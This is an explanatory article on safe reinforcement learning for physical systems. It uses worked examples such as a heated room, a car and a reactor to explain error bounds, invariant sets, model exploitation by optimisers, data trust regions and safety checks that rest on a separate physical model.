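# Safe reinforcement learning for physical systems: trust regions and a separate physical model

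## Why learned controllers fail outside their data, and two safeguards

Safe reinforcement learning for physical systems is a branch of control engineering in which the controllers of machines, buildings and vehicles use data to improve while staying within fixed limits. For example, a heating system should use less energy without letting the room go cold, and a robot arm should work faster without hitting anyone. The field combines models and proofs from control theory with machine learning methods that use measurements to improve behaviour. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) count 182 papers in one series of conference sessions since 2016.

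The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment, such as temperature or speed. The *input* is the controller's command, and a *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an input. A thermostat's policy is to heat when the room is too cold. In *reinforcement learning*, a program finds the policy by trial and error. It applies inputs, records the resulting states, gives each step a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Schoellig and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning methods best suited to control need enormous amounts of data and come with no safety guarantee. A designer can subtract reward for dangerous behaviour, which discourages it but does not rule it out.

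A *model* predicts the next state from the present state and input, so a program can test plans by calculation before anything moves. The *physical model* comes from physics or from fitting a linear equation to measurements (system identification), and engineers keep it together with a bound on its error. The *learned model* is a more flexible function, often a neural network, fitted to data, and it often supplies only a correction to the physical model. In *model predictive control* (MPC), the controller uses a model directly to optimise a short plan at each step, applies only the first input, then measures the new state and plans again. Other methods run a learned model many times to produce artificial experience and train a policy on it.

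### A heated room

One room is enough to show how these parts fit together. Let x be the room's deviation from its target temperature, in degrees, and let u be the heating (positive) or cooling (negative) input. From one time step to the next,

x_next = 0.9x + 0.5u + g

A tenth of any deviation disappears by itself at each step, and one unit of input moves the temperature by half a degree. Those two terms are the physical model, and g is everything it leaves out. The room must stay within two degrees of its target, so |x| may be at most 2, and the equipment also limits |u| to 2. The engineers do not know g, but they assume it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This range is the *error bound*, W. Sunshine through the window actually makes g equal to 0.15. In *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011) write the general problem in this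 form, as a linear model plus an unknown error inside a known set.

The physical model predicts that a room at its target temperature stays there with the heating off. The real room warms by 0.15 degrees in the first step and eventually settles 1.5 degrees above the target, which is within the limits but not comfortable. If a learned model had captured the 0.15-degree rise from measurements, the controller would cool slightly, with u = −0.3, and the room would stay exactly on target. Learning is useful here because it can correct for an effect missing from the equations.

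### Why a state within the limits can still be unsafe

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety checks for complex controllers, gives the example of a car driving straight at a wall. At speed v, with maximum deceleration ū, the car needs a distance of v²/(2ū) to stop. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses this formula to separate safe states from states where a collision is unavoidable. At 20 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 40 metres. If the wall is 30 metres away, the car has not yet hit anything or broken any limit, but no input can prevent a collision.

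*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms precisely. The constraint set contains every state that satisfies the limits now. A safe set is a part of the constraint set in which, from every state, some sequence of inputs keeps the system inside the safe set. If this holds forever, the set is an *invariant set*. When the model has errors, it must hold despite every error within the bound. The paper's running example is a small car on a race track, whose state consists of two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. The paper plots the largest safe set separately for different speeds, because a position on the track may be safe for a slow car but not for a fast one.

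The room is an easier case. From x = 2 with the heating off, the next deviation is at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2, so the whole permitted range is invariant, but there is no margin unless the controller also cools. Cooling at full power lowers the temperature by one degree per step, which would keep the range invariant even if |g| could reach 1.2. Every permitted state therefore has a safe input, and the room leaves the range only if the controller chooses a bad one. Because a car has momentum, a controller that compares only the next state with the limits can pass every check until it reaches a state from which no input keeps the car within them. The designers of such a system need an invariant set before they let a learned policy choose the speed.

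### How an optimiser makes model error worse

Data constrain a learned model only where someone has taken measurements. Between and beyond those measurements, its predictions depend on the form its designer chose. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this with a car crossing bumpy ground, one stretch of which has no measurements. When they gave the model periodic functions that matched the true bumps, it predicted the missing stretch well. With the wrong functions or badly set parameters, the model predicted the stretch poorly and underestimated its uncertainty. The underestimated uncertainty is the bigger problem, because a controller that relies on it gets no warning that the predictions are poor.

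Such errors do more harm when a controller searches for the best plan than they would if it picked its inputs at random. An optimiser compares many candidate plans and keeps the one with the best predicted score. Some plans score well because they are good and others because the model overestimates them, so choosing the highest score favours both. If the model underestimates a good plan, the optimiser passes over it. The errors that remain in the chosen plan are therefore overestimates, and they tend to be largest where data are missing. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, describes the result as artificially high returns that do not carry over to the real system.

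Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) give an industrial example in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. The task in their benchmark, a chemical reactor with three valves, is to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below 300 kilopascals. They trained a neural network on records of conventional controllers running the process, then used an optimiser to plan the valve movements with that network. The plan moved the valves abruptly. When they applied it without replanning, the process deviated far from the network's prediction and the pressure exceeded the limit. The conventional controllers had made the same change in production without these problems.

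A better optimiser can produce worse results. On a simulated running robot, the same researchers planned on three trained models with different optimisers. One optimiser sampled many plans and refined the best of them, reaching an average return of 10,955. Another followed the model's gradients, which is usually a more efficient way to search, but it failed completely because its inputs drove the simulator into unstable states. Both used the same models, so the difference came from the search. With a penalty on plans unlike the training data, the gradient method reached 12,796. The sampling method rose to 12,967 with the same penalty, but the spread between runs was around 3,000, so the gradient method's improvement is the firmer finding.

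The problem is much more serious in some tasks than in others. Boney and colleagues saw no exploitation on a simple cart-and-pole system, which their model had learned well after a few episodes. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on a simulated two-link pendulum, and suggests that a short planning horizon and replanning at every step kept them small. But replanning does not always help. On the running robot it made exploitation worse, because each new search started from the previous solution and so took the optimisation further. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) found that learned models frequently overestimated reward under planning where the true model did not, especially in tasks where two moving bodies touch. Training several models and comparing them, a common way to detect uncertainty, was not enough to prevent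 the overestimation.

There is also a theoretical result. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) counts a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when reality ranks them the other way round. Leaving aside trivial cases, the paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, a model either orders all of them exactly as reality does or reverses at least one pair. This remains true if one looks only at nearly optimal policies. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and inputs, which excludes a real room or car, and it counts reversals far too small to matter. Its practical value lies in a second theorem, on how far ahead one can safely plan. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that model and reality give to any outcome of a single step, and let ε be the largest reversal, in total reward,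 that the designer will tolerate. No larger reversal can occur as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, that gives 11 steps. If δ rises to 0.04, the horizon falls to 6 steps. A controller should therefore plan fewer steps ahead on the learned model where data are thin, which is consistent with the explanation in *Dream-MPC*.

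### Two safeguards for two failures

The most direct remedy is to collect more data wherever the model proves wrong, and *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends this where possible. On a reactor or a car, however, finding out where the model is wrong may mean having an accident. As an alternative, the same paper suggests confining the optimisation to the conditions that the data cover.

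A *data trust region* is the set of states and inputs close enough to the training data for the controller to rely on the learned model. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) optimises the wings of small gliders together with their flight controls, using a neural network to predict the aerodynamics. Without a data trust region, the optimiser moved to wing shapes for which the network was unreliable. A *policy trust region* limits how much one training update may change the policy, usually by limiting the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions.

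The second safeguard is to keep the physical model, with its error bound, separate from the learned one. The controller uses the learned model to choose inputs that perform well, but applies them only if the physical model shows that they are safe under every error within the bound. Aswani and colleagues build this check into MPC. They do not let the learned model loosen the limits, however good it seems, because a learning-based controller can perform arbitrarily badly when its learned model does not match the true system. A *safety filter* makes a similar check on the output of any trained policy.

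The room example shows why an engineer needs both safeguards. Suppose electricity is cheap for the next hour, and the controller must store as much heat as the limit allows. The room is at x = 1.8. The engineers collected their data in cloudy, windy weather, so the learned model estimates g as −0.1 instead of 0.15. It therefore predicts that u = 0.96 will bring the room exactly to the limit of 2, but in the sunshine the room reaches 2.25. A data trust region would not have prevented this if the records contained many similar temperatures and inputs, because the weather had changed and nobody had recorded it. The physical model prevents it by allowing for an error of 0.2, which limits u to 0.36, and the room ends at 1.95. This loses a little performance, since a controller that used the true g could have set u to 0.46.

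Now suppose the room starts at its target, x = 0. Even full heating takes it to 1.2 at most under the assumed bound, so the physical model accepts every input the equipment can deliver. Suppose also that all the data come from inputs between −1 and 1, and that the learned model wrongly predicts very cheap heating at full power. The optimiser chooses u = 2 and the room goes to 1.15, so the occupants are too warm and the bill is high. A trust region that kept |u| near the sampled range would have prevented this, but the physical model could not, because it only checks whether the room stays within its limits.

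The bumpy-ground example is the main argument against using one model that reports its own uncertainty, even though that might seem simpler. The reported uncertainty was too small in the conditions where the controller needed it. But the physical model's bound is an assumption too. Aswani and colleagues suggest that engineers can compute it from the errors left over after fitting the model, and those errors come from particular conditions. If somebody opens a window in January and g falls to −0.6, a check based on a bound of 0.2 is no longer valid. Staying near familiar conditions makes such a surprise less likely, but a trust region in x and u can't rule it out because it doesn't limit outside disturbances.

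Engineers first build the physical model and bound its error, because the bound determines how much margin every later plan must leave. They then collect data, fit the learned model, and mark out the region that the data cover. They can design the controller only after these steps, because it uses both models and must stay within the region. Next, they test it on the real equipment, and they monitor it for as long as it runs, since a new window or tenant changes g.

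## Building the physical model and bounding its error

Engineers usually make the physical model linear, because they can then calculate its worst case. In general form,

x_next = Ax + Bu + g(x, u)

Here x and u may be lists of numbers, in which case A and B are matrices. In the room example, A is 0.9 and B is 0.5. Aswani and colleagues observe that an error bound W always exists if g is continuous, because the limits keep x and u within a bounded region. It is harder to find a bound that is large enough to hold but small enough to leave the controller some freedom.

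When physical equations exist, the engineer picks an operating point and replaces each curve in the equations with its tangent at that point. Aswani and colleagues did this for a simulated jet-engine compressor, in which the air flow can start to oscillate and damage the engine. The model's state consists of the air flow, pressure rise, throttle opening and throttle speed. They chose an operating point with a flow of 0.5, the middle of the permitted range from 0 to 1.

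Where no equations exist, the engineer fits A and B to recorded data by least squares. Schoellig and colleagues give the formula. If the columns of M hold the recorded states and inputs, and the columns of X⁺ hold the states one step later, then

[A B] = X⁺Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the records contain enough variation. Suppose a thermostat set u = −0.8x throughout the recording. Then x_next = 0.9x + 0.5u + error simplifies to x_next = 0.5x + error, and no calculation can recover the coefficients of x and u separately from those records.

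### How errors accumulate over a plan

We assume for now that the room's bound of 0.2 degrees is correct. An error in one step shifts the starting point of the next, so the designer has to work out how far errors can build up over a whole plan. If the controller chose all its inputs in advance and never corrected them, the room could be 0.2 degrees from the plan after one step, 0.38 after two and 1.3 after ten. With more steps, the maximum deviation approaches 2 degrees, the entire distance from the target to the limit.

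Feedback prevents this. The controller applies the planned input plus K times the difference between the actual and the planned state, where K is the *feedback gain*. From one step to the next, A + BK multiplies that difference. The gain is stabilising if every eigenvalue of A + BK is smaller than one in magnitude, because differences then die away. With K = −0.8 in the room, the factor is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. After i steps the accumulated error lies in

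R_i = W + (A + BK)W + … + (A + BK)^(i−1)W

where adding sets means taking every sum of one element from each. For the room this gives 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, then 0.35, approaching 0.4. The designer subtracts these widths from the real limit of 2, which is *constraint tightening*. The planned inputs need stricter limits too, because the feedback may have to add up to 0.8 times the accumulated error.

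| Steps ahead | Largest accumulated error | Limit on planned state | Limit on planned input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| Long run | approaches 0.4 | approaches 1.6 | approaches 1.68 |

A plan that predicts 1.65 degrees three steps ahead is therefore acceptable, because the real room will then be at most 2 degrees. To account for sensor noise, Aswani and colleagues add the set of possible measurement errors to W, so a thermometer that can be wrong by 0.05 degrees would raise the room's bound to 0.25 degrees.

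Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, use a simpler variant that subtracts the same error set, large enough for the long run, at every step. In the room, the limit is therefore 1.6 from the start. The controller has less freedom in the first steps, but the designer has only one set to compute.

The choice of gain affects all of these numbers. With K = −1.8 the factor A + BK is zero, so each error disappears after one step and the planned state may reach 1.8 at every step. But if the room were two degrees too warm, the feedback would require 3.6 units of cooling, and the equipment can deliver only 2. Aswani and colleagues chose a gentle gain for the compressor, with eigenvalues between 0.75 and 0.99, close to those of the engine without control, so errors shrink slowly. Along the direction with eigenvalue 0.99, they can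 build up to a hundred times the error of a single step, so the error bound has to be small for the design to work.

### Computing an invariant set

The tightened limits keep a plan safe only up to its last step, so the plan must also end inside an invariant set, again with a margin for accumulated error. The later proof that the controller always has a safe plan depends on this set.

An invariant set, as defined earlier, only needs to have some safe input at every state. Schoellig and colleagues call this *control invariance*, and they call a set *forward invariant* if one given policy keeps the system inside it. A forward invariant set is easier to compute because the policy fixes the input at each state. The designer starts with all states that satisfy the limits and at which the equipment can deliver the policy's input. The designer then deletes every state from which some error in W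 could push the system out of the remaining set, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete.

For the room with u = −0.8x and a bound of 0.2, the calculation ends at once. From x = 2 the next state is at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the whole range from −2 to 2 is invariant. With a bound of 1.1, the next state stays within 2 only if |x| is at most 1.8, within 1.8 only if |x| is at most 1.4, and within 1.4 only if |x| is at most 0.6, and the fourth round removes all the remaining states.

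An empty result may only mean that the gain was badly chosen. With u = −x the factor is 0.4, and from x = 2 the room reaches at most 0.8 + 1.1 = 1.9, so the full range is invariant again. The full range stays invariant for bounds up to 1.0 with u = −0.8x, and up to 1.2 with u = −x.

No controller can tolerate a worst-case error W above 1.2, the value found earlier for full-power cooling. Suppose an invariant set exists within the limits, and let r be its warmest state. The strongest cooling takes the room from r to 0.9r − 1, and the worst error then adds W. Because the set is invariant, the result cannot exceed r, so W is at most 1 + 0.1r. Since r is at most 2, W is at most 1.2.

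With more than a few state variables, the sets become hard to describe. Aswani and colleagues note that the exact set can need infinitely many inequalities, but that finitely many steps give an invariant approximation as close as desired. Wabersich and Zeilinger use only ellipsoids, which remain manageable in larger systems. During operation, they enlarge the final region by adding the states from earlier successful plans and all the states between them. This is valid if their optimisation problem is convex, because a weighted average of two safe plans is then also safe.

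### A bound that is too small or too large

Suppose the open window from the earlier example raises the room's error to 0.4, while the design still assumes 0.2. The controller may plan to be at 1.8 after one step, because its calculation allows for a further 0.2. The room can then reach 2.2, which is above the limit of 2. The optimiser still reports a safe plan, but the guarantee no longer holds. The later section on monitoring covers how to detect this in operation.

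Making W generous quickly shrinks the range in which the controller can plan. With u = −0.8x, accumulated error approaches twice the bound, so a bound of 0.5 takes away half of the permitted range in a long plan. At 1.0, the limit on the planned state approaches zero and the limit on the planned input approaches 0.4, so in the long run the controller may only plan to stay at the target. The design is still safe, but there is nothing left for a learned model to improve. Above 1.2, there is no safe design to start from.

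When the invariant set is empty, the engineer can try another gain, install stronger equipment or improve the model. Narrowing the operating range may also help if the error shrinks faster than the limits do, as it can after linearisation. Trimming W until a set appears would only hide the failure.

### Bounds from equations and from residuals

For the compressor, Aswani and colleagues derived W from Taylor's theorem, which bounds how far a curve can be from its tangent. The rate of change of the flow Φ contains the term −Φ³/2, whose second derivative is −3Φ. Within the permitted range, this derivative has a magnitude of at most 3, and the flow is at most 0.5 from the operating point. The tangent's error is therefore at most ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 0.375, or roughly 0.004 over one time step of 0.01. Halving the range, so that the flow stayed between 0.25 and 0.75, would reduce this part of the bound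 from 0.375 to about 0.07, a factor of about five.

They then added a small safety margin, which they describe as subjectively chosen, to cover numerical errors. The guarantee depends on the nonlinear equations being accurate, because the remainder measures the linear model's distance from those equations, not from a real engine. Their simulation used those equations as the engine, but real hardware would need a separate allowance for wear or a wrong coefficient.

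Residuals avoid that problem because they come from the real system. For the room, the engineers compute x_next − 0.9x − 0.5u for every recorded step. If the largest value is 0.16, they might add a margin and set W to 0.2. They should use data held out from the fit, since fitting makes the residuals small on the data it uses. This method assumes that the error will never exceed W during operation, and records from a cloudy month don't support that assumption for July.

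Wabersich and Zeilinger attach a probability to this kind of inference without using W. They simulated a mass on a spring, with a model whose parameters were 20 per cent wrong, took 600 measurements spread evenly over the permitted states and inputs, and computed the residuals. An optimiser then searched for the smallest ellipse in which, from any point, applying the feedback and adding any one of the 600 residuals gives another point in the ellipse. They report that the ellipse is valid for all possible errors with probability 0.97.

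Their theorem supports a narrower claim, that a new error has a probability of at most ε of breaking the condition, with a confidence calculated from the number of samples. With 600 samples and ε = 0.03, the chance that this claim is wrong is roughly 1 in 70,000. But the 3 per cent applies to each new error, so a controller that runs for 100 steps could meet three that break the condition. The theorem also requires the errors in operation to come from the same distribution as the samples. This may not hold for a controller that spends its time near a limit, where performance is often best, because it doesn't visit states evenly.

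### Shrinking the bound as data arrive

Engineers may also be unsure of the numbers in A and B, and Schoellig and colleagues show how to include this uncertainty in W. If A may be wrong by ΔA and B by ΔB, the total error is ΔA x + ΔB u + w, where w is the outside disturbance, and W must contain this sum for every permitted state and input. Suppose one unit of heating warms the room by between 0.4 and 0.6 degrees. At full power, this adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the error, and the room's bound doubles to 0.4.

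*Set-membership estimation* reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters as measurements arrive. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) keeps a set of possible parameter values. After each measurement, it removes the values that could explain that measurement only with a disturbance larger than the assumed bound.

In the sunlit room, the true effect of heating is 0.5 and the sun adds 0.15. Starting from the target, full heating brings the room to 1.15. If the disturbance was between −0.2 and 0.2, the effect of one unit must be between 0.475 and 0.675. Full cooling from the target brings the room to −0.85, which means the effect is between 0.325 and 0.525. Only values from 0.475 to 0.525 fit both measurements, so the total bound falls from 0.4 to 0.025 × 2 + 0.2 = 0.25. Small inputs would have been almost useless,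 because a single measurement at u = 0.2 determines the effect only to within ±1.

The method takes the disturbance bound as given, so the error bound can never fall below 0.2. If the disturbance bound is too small, the method can rule out the true parameter value. For example, if the engineers had assumed disturbances of at most 0.1, the heating measurement would have put the effect between 0.525 and 0.625, which excludes the true value of 0.5. The cooling measurement would have given 0.375 to 0.475, and the contradiction would have revealed the mistake. But if the engineers had only heated at full power, each new measurement would have confirmed the wrong range. The guarantee therefore depends on the disturbance bound and the initial parameter range being correct. The parameters must also stay constant, because the method never restores a value it has ruled out.

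When these assumptions hold, the gain can be large. Didier and colleagues simulated chains of masses joined by springs of unknown stiffness, with a very small disturbance whose bound they knew. They measured the region from which their controller could find a safe plan, as a share of the volume within the limits. After 30 seconds of data, this region had grown from 62 to 75 per cent for three masses and from 24 to 48 per cent for eight. The earlier method of Wabersich and Zeilinger, with all the uncertainty about the springs included in a fixed W, certified only 38 per cent for three masses. For eight masses, Didier and colleagues could not compute that method's invariant set. The comparison favours adaptation most where many parameters are uncertain, but the simulations used a correct disturbance bound, so they do not test whether assuming one is realistic.

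### Gaussian-process bounds

A single bound W for all conditions must be as large as the worst error anywhere. A *Gaussian process* can give a different bound at each state and input. It is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from nearby measurements and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points are related, and this choice determines how fast the uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

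One measurement is enough to show how much depends on the kernel. Let the model's error be typically about 0.1 degrees and the measurement noise 0.02. With a common bell-shaped kernel of length scale ℓ, the variance of the prediction at a distance d from the measurement is

0.1² − 0.1⁴ e^(−d²/ℓ²) / (0.1² + 0.02²)

One degree away, the standard deviation is 0.080 with a length scale of 1 and 0.028 with a length scale of 5. The data are identical, so the bound is almost three times narrower only because the designer assumed a smoother function. The guarantee therefore depends on the kernel and its settings, and usually also on the noise being independent and Gaussian. The same failure occurs on a larger scale in Schoellig and colleagues' bumpy-ground example, where wrong settings made the model overconfident. Engineers can tune the length scale to fit the data, but they can't check it where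 measurements are missing.

Planning makes the error harder to bound because a Gaussian process predicts one step, while MPC needs predictions over many, and the uncertain result of each step becomes the input to the next. Schoellig and colleagues list several approximations for carrying this uncertainty forward, some of which ignore the correlation between successive predictions. A 95 per cent bound on each step therefore does not give a 95 per cent bound on the whole plan. They also mention a more cautious method, which encloses the possible states at each step in an ellipsoid and uses the whole ellipsoid as the input to the next step.

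### Conformal bounds for learned dynamics

*Conformal calibration* bounds the model's error without a kernel or a Gaussian assumption. The engineer takes recorded errors from data not used to fit the model and sorts them by size. If the next error is exchangeable with these, meaning that the order of the errors carries no information, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 recorded errors, the next error is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest with probability at least 95 per cent. With fewer than 19, the method gives no finite bound at that level.

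This guarantee depends on exchangeability, which a controller easily breaks by moving to states that the records don't cover. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) try to extend the method to those states in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*. They use a neural network instead of a separate physical model to predict the next state. A second network predicts the size and direction of the first network's error, which gives an ellipsoid around each prediction. Calibration data then determine how far to inflate the ellipsoid. A recorded error at distance d from the planned state and input has weight ρ^d, where ρ is at most 1, so nearby records count most. Far from all records, the weights become so small that the method can return an infinite bound.

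The MPC then uses the ellipsoids through *system level synthesis*, which chooses the feedback together with the plan. The optimiser chooses how later inputs respond to each possible error, rather than fixing K in advance, and tightens the limits to allow for the resulting spread of states. After every step, the controller adds the newly observed error to its calibration data.

In simulation, Srinivasan and colleagues compared this method with MPC that used the same learned model without tightening the constraints. A car had to cross a strip of ground missing from the training data, where the steering and acceleration behaved differently. Plain MPC failed in two of ten runs and the new method in none. A variant with round error sets instead of ellipsoids failed once. In another test, a quadcopter had to fly around an obstacle inside a zone of unfamiliar downward acceleration. The new method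 succeeded in eight of ten runs and plain MPC in four. One of the new method's two failures was numerical and caused no collision. For the car, the new method took about 130 milliseconds to solve each step, compared with 53 for plain MPC.

Ten runs per method are too few to distinguish zero failures from one. A test that started the car outside the training region is more informative about the bounds. Its prediction errors fell outside the ellipsoids at first, when the model had the least data about the car's surroundings, and came back inside only as new data arrived.

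That result is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts a penalty from the guaranteed probability for the difference between calibration and operating conditions. To limit the penalty, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the error distribution changes with distance at no more than a given rate. They also assume that the calibration data are independent of the trajectory, but acknowledge that adding data during operation may violate this. Their implementation leaves out the linearisation error, which they found to be small, so the tested controller doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions.

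The guarantee also weakens each time the controller solves for a new plan. The researchers planned 15 steps ahead and allowed a failure probability of 0.1/15 at each step. If the system carries out one plan to the end, it stays within the limits with probability at least 90 per cent, minus the penalties. But MPC applies only the first input of each plan before solving again, and each solve adds another 0.1/15 to the allowed failure probability. Before any penalty, the guaranteed probability of staying within the limits is 90 per cent after 15 solves, 33 per cent after 100 and zero after 150. At zero, the theorem gives no assurance of safety, though a crash is not certain. To keep 90 per cent over 1,000 solves, the designer would have to allow only 0.0001 per step, and a finite bound at that level needs at least 9,999 calibration points even if all of them count fully. The car that started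 outside its training region had between 2,250 and 4,250.

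## Collecting data and fitting the fast learned model

Aswani and colleagues' design uses only the physical model to check safety, so engineers can choose the learned model for performance. They can base the choice on how much data the model needs, how quickly a computer can evaluate it and how well an optimiser can work with it.

### Learning the correction or the whole dynamics

Engineers first choose whether to learn the whole dynamics or only the correction g. Schoellig and colleagues cover both cases by writing the dynamics as a known part plus a learned part, and they set the known part to zero when there is no physical model. To learn only the correction (*residual learning*), engineers fit the learned model to the residuals of the recorded steps, Y = x_next − Ax − Bu.

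In the sunlit room every residual is 0.15, so a handful of measurements is enough to fit the learned model. A model of the whole dynamics would also have to recover the 0.9 and the 0.5, which the previous section showed is impossible from the records of a thermostat that always sets u = −0.8x. The residuals in those records are still 0.15. However, the residuals are constant only if the physical coefficients are right. If one unit of heating really warmed the room by 0.6 degrees, the residual would be 0.15 + 0.1u, and with the same thermostat we could not tell from its records whether the extra term came from x or from u.

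Aswani and colleagues used residual learning in a real room in Berkeley. Their controller used only the thermostat's temperature readings to estimate the heat from people, equipment and sunshine.

Learning the whole dynamics makes sense when no simple physical model covers the operating range. In *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, Moore, Lee and Chen (2026) did this for a four-legged robot, whose motion changes abruptly whenever a foot lands. A correction to a linear model would have to capture all those impacts, so the linear part would save little work. Engineers may also learn the whole dynamics when their physical model is accurate but too slow, as with the nuclear reactor discussed below.

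### Linear corrections, neural networks and Gaussian processes

| | Linear correction | Neural network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data need | Usually low | High | Low to moderate |
| Time per prediction | Very short | Depends on network size | Grows with the number of measurements |
| Smoothness | Constant slope | Can be very uneven unless training limits it | Depends on the kernel |
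| Error estimate | Bounds on the coefficients | Hard to obtain reliably | Standard deviation at every point |

A linear correction adjusts the entries of A and B. Aswani and colleagues used one to fly a quadcopter. A linear correction would fail in the sunlit room because multiples of x and u are zero when both are zero, but the sun still adds 0.15 degrees. Adding a constant solves this. Schoellig and colleagues note that the engineer may add any fixed functions of x and u, including curved ones, and least squares still gives their coefficients directly. However, the engineer has to guess suitable functions.

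A neural network needs no such guess, but its flexibility means it needs more data. Gaussian processes are also flexible and work with fewer measurements, but their fitting time rises with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times the data therefore takes about a thousand times as long to fit, compared with ten times as long for a linear correction. Schoellig and colleagues describe a compromise, *Bayesian linear regression*, which uses fixed functions but gives a probability distribution for their coefficients. Its fitting time grows only in proportion to the data, but its predictions are overconfident when the functions are wrong, as on the bumpy ground.

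### How fast the model has to be

Moore and colleagues' robot plans with MPC 50 times per second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each decision. One of their optimisers samples plans at random and simulates 512 per decision, in four rounds of 128, which takes about 11.5 milliseconds. Another follows the model's gradients, simulates only 16 plans and takes about 8 milliseconds. A *surrogate* is a model fast enough to replace a slower one in calculations like these. The heated room changes so slowly that almost any model would be fast enough.

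A learned model can be slower than a physical one. In the compressor simulation of Aswani and colleagues, each decision took 0.3 seconds with the linear model, 0.9 seconds with a learned correction and 0.4 seconds with the full nonlinear equations. The learned correction performed as well as the nonlinear equations without anyone having to derive them, but the extra half second could make it too slow for a real engine.

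### A surrogate that supplies only the starting guess

A nuclear power station that follows the demand for electricity has to plan its control-rod movements a day ahead. If the grid operator changes the schedule at the last minute, the station needs a new plan quickly. With the full reactor model, 20 iterations of the optimiser take about 20 minutes. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (Beja-Battais, Dupré and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast learned surrogate to give the optimiser a better starting plan.

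They simulated 10,000 days of reactor operation with the full model and trained a small neural network, with at most 30,000 parameters, to reproduce the results. The network runs 100 to 500 times faster than the full model. When the schedule changes, an optimiser first uses the network to plan 144 rod movements, taking at most 5 per cent of the available time. It then uses the full model to improve that plan under the original limits.

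After a change of schedule and five iterations on the full model, the median plan cost 91 per cent less when started from the surrogate's plan than when started from zero rod movement. Starting from the previous plan reduced the cost by 31 per cent, and starting from the output of a network trained to imitate optimal plans reduced it by 72 per cent. That network's training data took about 100 hours to compute because each example required a complete optimisation. The surrogate's data took less than an hour because any simulated day is a usable example. The surrogate still helped when trained on 3,000 simulated days, but 1,000 were too few.

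Beja-Battais and colleagues compared three types of network under the same size limit. The best, a transformer, had a mean squared error of 35 and produced the savings above. The other two had errors of about 1,700 and 2,000, and plans that started from them cost about 70 per cent more than plans that started from nothing.

The surrogate's accuracy limits how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one. Suppose the surrogate's predicted trajectory is within M of the full model's for every permitted plan, and the cost changes by at most K per unit of distance. The surrogate may then underestimate the cost of the plan that looks best on it by up to KM and overestimate the cost of the truly best plan by up to KM, so the chosen plan's cost can exceed the best plan's by at most 2KM. This limits the harm from model exploitation only if M holds for every plan the optimiser might try, including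 plans unlike anything in the training data.

Beja-Battais and colleagues call their method inherently safe, because the full model always solves the final problem and a bad guess can only slow it down. But an operator who stopped early could receive an unsafe plan. Of the plans that came straight from the surrogate, 35 per cent broke the reactor's limits. Five iterations on the full model reduced this to 5 per cent, and ten reduced it to zero. In the worst of 20 runs, the plan after 20 iterations was 70 per cent more expensive than one started from zero. The final check also has no margin for errors in the full model. They tested the method only in simulation, and a real reactor would need a bound such as W as well.

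### Smoothness can matter more than accuracy

A gradient-based optimiser uses the slope of the model to decide how to change a plan. When a robot's foot hits the ground, forces jump and the slope becomes extremely steep. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks copy these jumps and add irregularities of their own where data are sparse. An optimiser can get stuck on these added irregularities even though they don't exist in the real robot.

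Their remedy limits the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which a change in the input can grow in the output. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound for the whole network. During training, a penalty applies whenever this product exceeds a threshold, which they set at 10,000 for the robot. The bound is usually far above the network's true constant, so the threshold has to be tuned by experiment. Learning slowed when the threshold was very low, and a very high threshold made no difference.

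They also replaced the usual squared-error loss with one based on the Cauchy distribution, which counts an error e roughly as log(1 + e²) after scaling. With squared errors, an error of 10 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 1, so a few hard landings can dominate the result. With the Cauchy loss, it counts less than seven times as much.

The smoother network controlled the robot better even though its predictions were less accurate. Its average one-step error was 0.571, compared with 0.476 for an ordinary network trained with the same error measure. In simulation with the gradient-based optimiser, the ordinary network failed all five trials of trotting sideways and all five of galloping, while the smooth network succeeded in all ten. A trial counted as a failure if the robot's body or hips touched the ground. With the sampling optimiser, which doesn't use gradients, the smooth network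 succeeded in all five trials of sideways trotting and the ordinary network in none. The five trials varied the starting position but used one trained network of each kind, picked from four for its trotting, so they provide little evidence of how much results differ between training runs. However, a separate comparison supports the same conclusion. The network with the lowest prediction error over several steps had a control cost of 89.5, while a smooth network of the same size had a cost of 11.8.

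Engineers therefore have to run each candidate learned model inside the controller, in simulation first, and compare the resulting behaviour as well as the prediction error.

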